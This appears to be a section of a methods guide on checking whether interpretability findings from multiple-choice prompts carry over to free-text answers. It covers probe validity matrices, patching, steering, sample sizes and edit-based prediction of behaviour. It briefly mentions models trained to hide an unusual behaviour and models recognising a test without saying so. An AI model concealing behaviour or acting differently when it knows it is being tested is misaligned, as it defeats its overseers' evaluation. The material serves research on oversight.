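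Each probe uses the model's state at the end of the answer to sort the items into two classes, so chance accuracy is 50%. To test a truth probe on politeness items, the researcher counts "true" as "polite". The numbers in the next two tables are invented. In the first table, the trait has the largest effect.

| Probe trained on | Truth, letters | Politeness, letters | Truth, text | Politeness, text |
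|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, letters | 93% | 54% | 85% | 51% |
| Politeness, letters | 52% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Truth, text | 82% | 49% | 91% | 53% |
| Politeness, text | 51% | 86% | 55% | 94% |

Probes average 85% when tested on the same trait in the other format, which is good convergent evidence, and about 54% when tested on the other trait in the same format, which is good discriminant evidence. The researcher can conclude that truth and politeness can be read separately, and in much the same way in both formats.

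In the second table, the format dominates.

| Probe trained on | Truth, letters | Politeness, letters | Truth, text | Politeness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, letters | 94% | 86% | 55% | 51% |
| Politeness, letters | 84% | 95% | 49% | 56% |
| Truth, text | 53% | 50% | 92% | 78% |
| Politeness, text | 51% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

Now the average accuracy is about 55% for the same trait in the other format and 81% for the other trait in the same format. This could happen if the right answers and the polite replies were usually option A in the multiple-choice version and usually longer in the text version. The probes would then detect A in one format and length in the other. The accuracies on the diagonal are almost the same as before, so a researcher who tested each probe only on its own kind of data would not notice the problem.

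If accuracy were high in every cell, the probes might be detecting something more general, such as whether an answer is good. An accuracy of 15% on the other trait would be as worrying as 85%, because the probe would still be responding to that trait, only in reverse.

A probe can also have perfect accuracy and still respond to the wrong thing. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and take the score

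$$s = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Every item with $T=1$ scores at least 1 and every item with $T=0$ scores at most $\alpha$, so the score ranks all items correctly even though it partly measures $N$. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which good service usually went with good food. Several probes for Qwen 2.5 7B were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. But changing only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without this correlation greatly reduced the effect.

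Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that Campbell and Fiske's guidelines rely on raw correlations and provide no formal tests. They recommend correcting for measurement error and then testing whether one group of correlations is higher than another. They also stress that a "method" can be worth studying in its own right. A researcher who wants to understand symbol binding, for example, would be interested in the probes that learned to detect A.

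### Six tests, in order

The matrix covers only information that a probe can read. Testing whether components, interventions or predictions of behaviour carry over requires other experiments. The experiments below start with the checks that make later results interpretable.

**1. A researcher can hold the content fixed and vary the format.** Each question should appear in both formats, and each concept equally often in both, as in Devbunova's two-by-two design. To write such questions, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* turns each multiple-choice item into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with several paraphrases of each, and checks them with automatic filters and human annotators.

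A researcher can give a model matched multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same questions and compare its answers to test whether behaviour in one format predicts behaviour in the other. If the answers often differ, an internal measurement that explains the model's letter choices may not predict its free-form answers, even if the same information can be read from the model's internal states in both formats.

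Uncrossed data can be almost useless for testing whether a finding carries over. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the multiple-choice questions and real user requests that Nguyen and colleagues used to test their evaluation-awareness probe. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993.

A researcher also needs more than one pair of prompt templates. Noël kept the task text identical across 36 combinations of wording that presented it as a test or as ordinary use. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different wordings averaged 0.37.

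**2. Permuting the letters and the option texts.** A researcher can permute these separately, so that an option's letter, place and content vary independently. With four options, 16 versions are enough to put every option in every place with every letter once. This tests a precondition for the transfer of information and components. If a probe follows the letter or the place instead of the content, or if a component matters only for the letter or the place, the finding may still be valid, but it is about selecting from a list, which open questions don't have.

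**3. Train a probe in one format and test it in the other, in both directions.** This tests the transfer of information. The raw accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how well any probe could do in the new format, so it helps to compare it with a probe trained there:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{letters}\to\text{text}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{text}\to\text{text}} - 0.5}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and 0.5 is chance. For truth, $R$ is 0.35/0.41, or about 0.85, in the first invented table and 0.05/0.42, or about 0.12, in the second. When only the probe trained on letters fails, the information is readable in text but along a different direction. When both probes fail, the information may be absent at that position or present in a form the probe can't read. Results can also depend on which format is used for training and which for testing, as they did with short and long answers in Obeso and colleagues' study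 of invented facts.

**4. A researcher can patch activations from one format into the other.** This tests whether the same components produce the answer in both formats. Suppose the model answers "A", the label for yellow, in a multiple-choice run. The researcher copies the outputs of the suspected components from that run into an open-ended run where the right answer is grey. If the model then writes "yellow", the components carry the colour in a form the model can use in free text. If it writes "A", they carry the letter. If nothing changes, the model may not use those components in free text, or the researcher may have patched the wrong position. A patch between two open-ended runs shows how large an effect to expect.

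Opiełka and colleagues patched activations between formats in all six combinations, and some of the heads that mattered within a format also mattered across formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used patching to correct a Llama 3 model when it got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another. The formats were symbols, Python code and word problems. Copying the activations of shared neurons from the correct run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. As controls, they also copied activations from a different calculation and patched randomly chosen neurons.

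However, the neurons came from layers where a probe could already read the answer, so the patch may have supplied a finished result instead of repairing the calculation. All three formats also ended in a single-token answer, so the experiment doesn't test longer answers, which are the hardest part of the change to free text.

**5. Applying the same intervention in both formats.** A researcher can build one steering vector from letter choices and another from written answers, add each to the model's activations while it writes, and divide the first vector's effect by the second's. Tan and colleagues call this ratio relative steerability. A low ratio means that the finding didn't transfer. If neither vector has an effect, the test is inconclusive.

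This test is necessary even after a successful probe. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions associated with a model giving in and changing its answer. It tested one direction in each of three models, with validation scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the first two had no effect on behaviour, though the first was clearly better than chance as a probe. Removing the third lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Because each model had only one direction, we can't tell whether the score or the model made the difference.

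**6. A researcher can score the written answers with a checked grader.** The first and fifth tests also depend on the grader, so it makes sense to check it on a small sample before running anything else. Contreras, for example, checked the model graders against human ratings on each trait and did not let a model grade other models from the same company.

A researcher can test whether a measurement from multiple choice predicts what the model writes. A failed prediction shows that the measurement doesn't carry over, but only if the grader is reliable. Suppose a model gives the same yes-or-no verdict in both formats every time, but the grader misreads 10% of the written verdicts. The model will seem to contradict itself on 10% of the items. The researcher can reduce this problem by replacing each answer letter with the text of its option and sending both kinds of answer to the same grader.

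### Where to read the state in a long answer

A long answer has no exact equivalent of the decision token, so the best place to read the model's state depends on the claim.

Researchers can best test whether a model has already settled on an answer by examining its state just before the answer begins, but they can learn little from that state about an answer the model works out while writing.

A researcher who averages over all the tokens doesn't have to guess where the decision happens, but averaging can dilute a brief signal. If a 200-token reply contains one 20-token sentence of medical advice, and only that sentence moves the state along the probe's direction, the average moves by a tenth as much. Longer replies will then have weaker signals just because they are longer. Averaging doesn't remove the effects of format either. In Noël's experiment, directions from different wordings were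 about equally dissimilar whether he averaged over the prompt (0.37) or took only its last token (0.35).

A probe that reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer is suitable for monitoring finished replies. It is poorly suited to finding what caused a reply, because it may only detect what the model has already written. A researcher can train a classifier on the text alone to measure how much of the probe's accuracy this could explain.

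Reporting all three positions is safest unless one clearly suits the claim better. If a reply has one crucial sentence, a researcher can also read the state just before it, but someone has to identify that sentence without looking at the probe's output.

### How many items are enough?

Many of these experiments use about 50 items. If a model answers 80% of 50 items correctly, the usual 95% interval is

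$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.11$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Getting it down to 3 points takes about 680.

A comparison between two formats is even less certain. With 50 different items in each format and accuracies near 80%, the margin on the difference is about 16 points. Using the same items in both formats helps, because then only the items with different results matter. If $b$ items are right only with letters and $c$ only in text, out of $n$, the difference and its approximate interval are

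$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $n=50$, $b=8$ and $c=4$, this gives a difference of 8 points, plus or minus 13. The true difference could be anywhere from 21 points in favour of letters to 5 in favour of text, so reporting only "no significant difference" would give readers very little information.

A null result is informative only with an upper bound on the effect. When an intervention changes none of 50 answers, the true rate of change could still be about 6%. In the triage study, interventions on the smaller Gemma model changed up to 2 of 60 answers, so the true rate could be about 10%.

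To argue that an effect is negligible, a researcher should decide in advance what size would matter, then check that the whole interval lies below it. Klein called two probes equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero. For the difference in accuracy between two formats, a margin of 5 percentage points might be reasonable. If the formats give different results on 20% of the items, a researcher needs about 220 items to meet this standard, even when the observed accuracies are equal. Klein also made placebo edits, such as replacing neutral words with synonyms, to see how much the scores moved when nothing important had changed.

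More items can't make up for too few prompt templates. Noël expresses the reliability of a comparison between models as

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V}{V + \dfrac{V_{\text{templates}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

where $k$ is the number of templates and $n$ the number of sets of items. $V$ is the variance due to real differences between models. $V_{\text{templates}}$ and $V_{\text{items}}$ measure how far models respond differently to different templates and to different items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is everything left over. In four Qwen models, reliability was 0.018 with one template and one set of items. Unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021, but unlimited templates would have raised it to 0.541. Four models are too few for precise estimates, though Noël's suggestion of about nine or ten templates seems a sensible starting point for anyone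 comparing models.

### Predicting what an edit will do

In all these tests, the researcher starts with a finding and looks for it in another format. A more demanding test is whether the finding helps anyone predict open-ended behaviour they haven't seen. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method from Anthropic that makes this test possible on a large scale.

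CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After the second model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

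The researchers turned such results into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To limit noise, the test included only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 15. Some versions of the predictor could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in words) or an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations).

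None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had a tool. Larger budgets for using the tools made no real difference. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as predictors with the tools than without them, and Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder (an AUROC of 0.654, against 0.793 without it).

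The natural-language autoencoder made Claude, the predictor, more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

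So a plausible description of what is active inside a model can add nothing to what a careful reader would predict from the text. Activations may still contain useful information, and interpretability may still be able to explain behaviour. The researchers excluded patching and steering because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about circuits found by patching. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide an unusual behaviour.

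The choice of behaviours also favours the transcript reader, because the causes were features of the prompt that a clean edit could change. An interpretability tool might add more when the question is whether a model recognised a test without saying so, but the answer is then hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence. They also point out that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's model reports lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript.

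The pipeline can be reused. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran it on Qwen3.6 27B to produce training data, with 10 replies per prompt instead of 30. With 10 replies, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points, so only large changes can be trusted.

A researcher could adapt CHIVE to test findings from multiple-choice prompts, although CHIVE did not do this itself. Suppose an analysis of letter choices in the triage task suggests that a mention of chest pain pushes a model towards the emergency option. The researcher would delete the chest pain from the message and measure how often the written replies still recommend emergency care. Almost anyone could predict that result without looking inside the model, so the edits worth running are those where the prediction from the internal explanation differs from what a reader of the transcript would predict.
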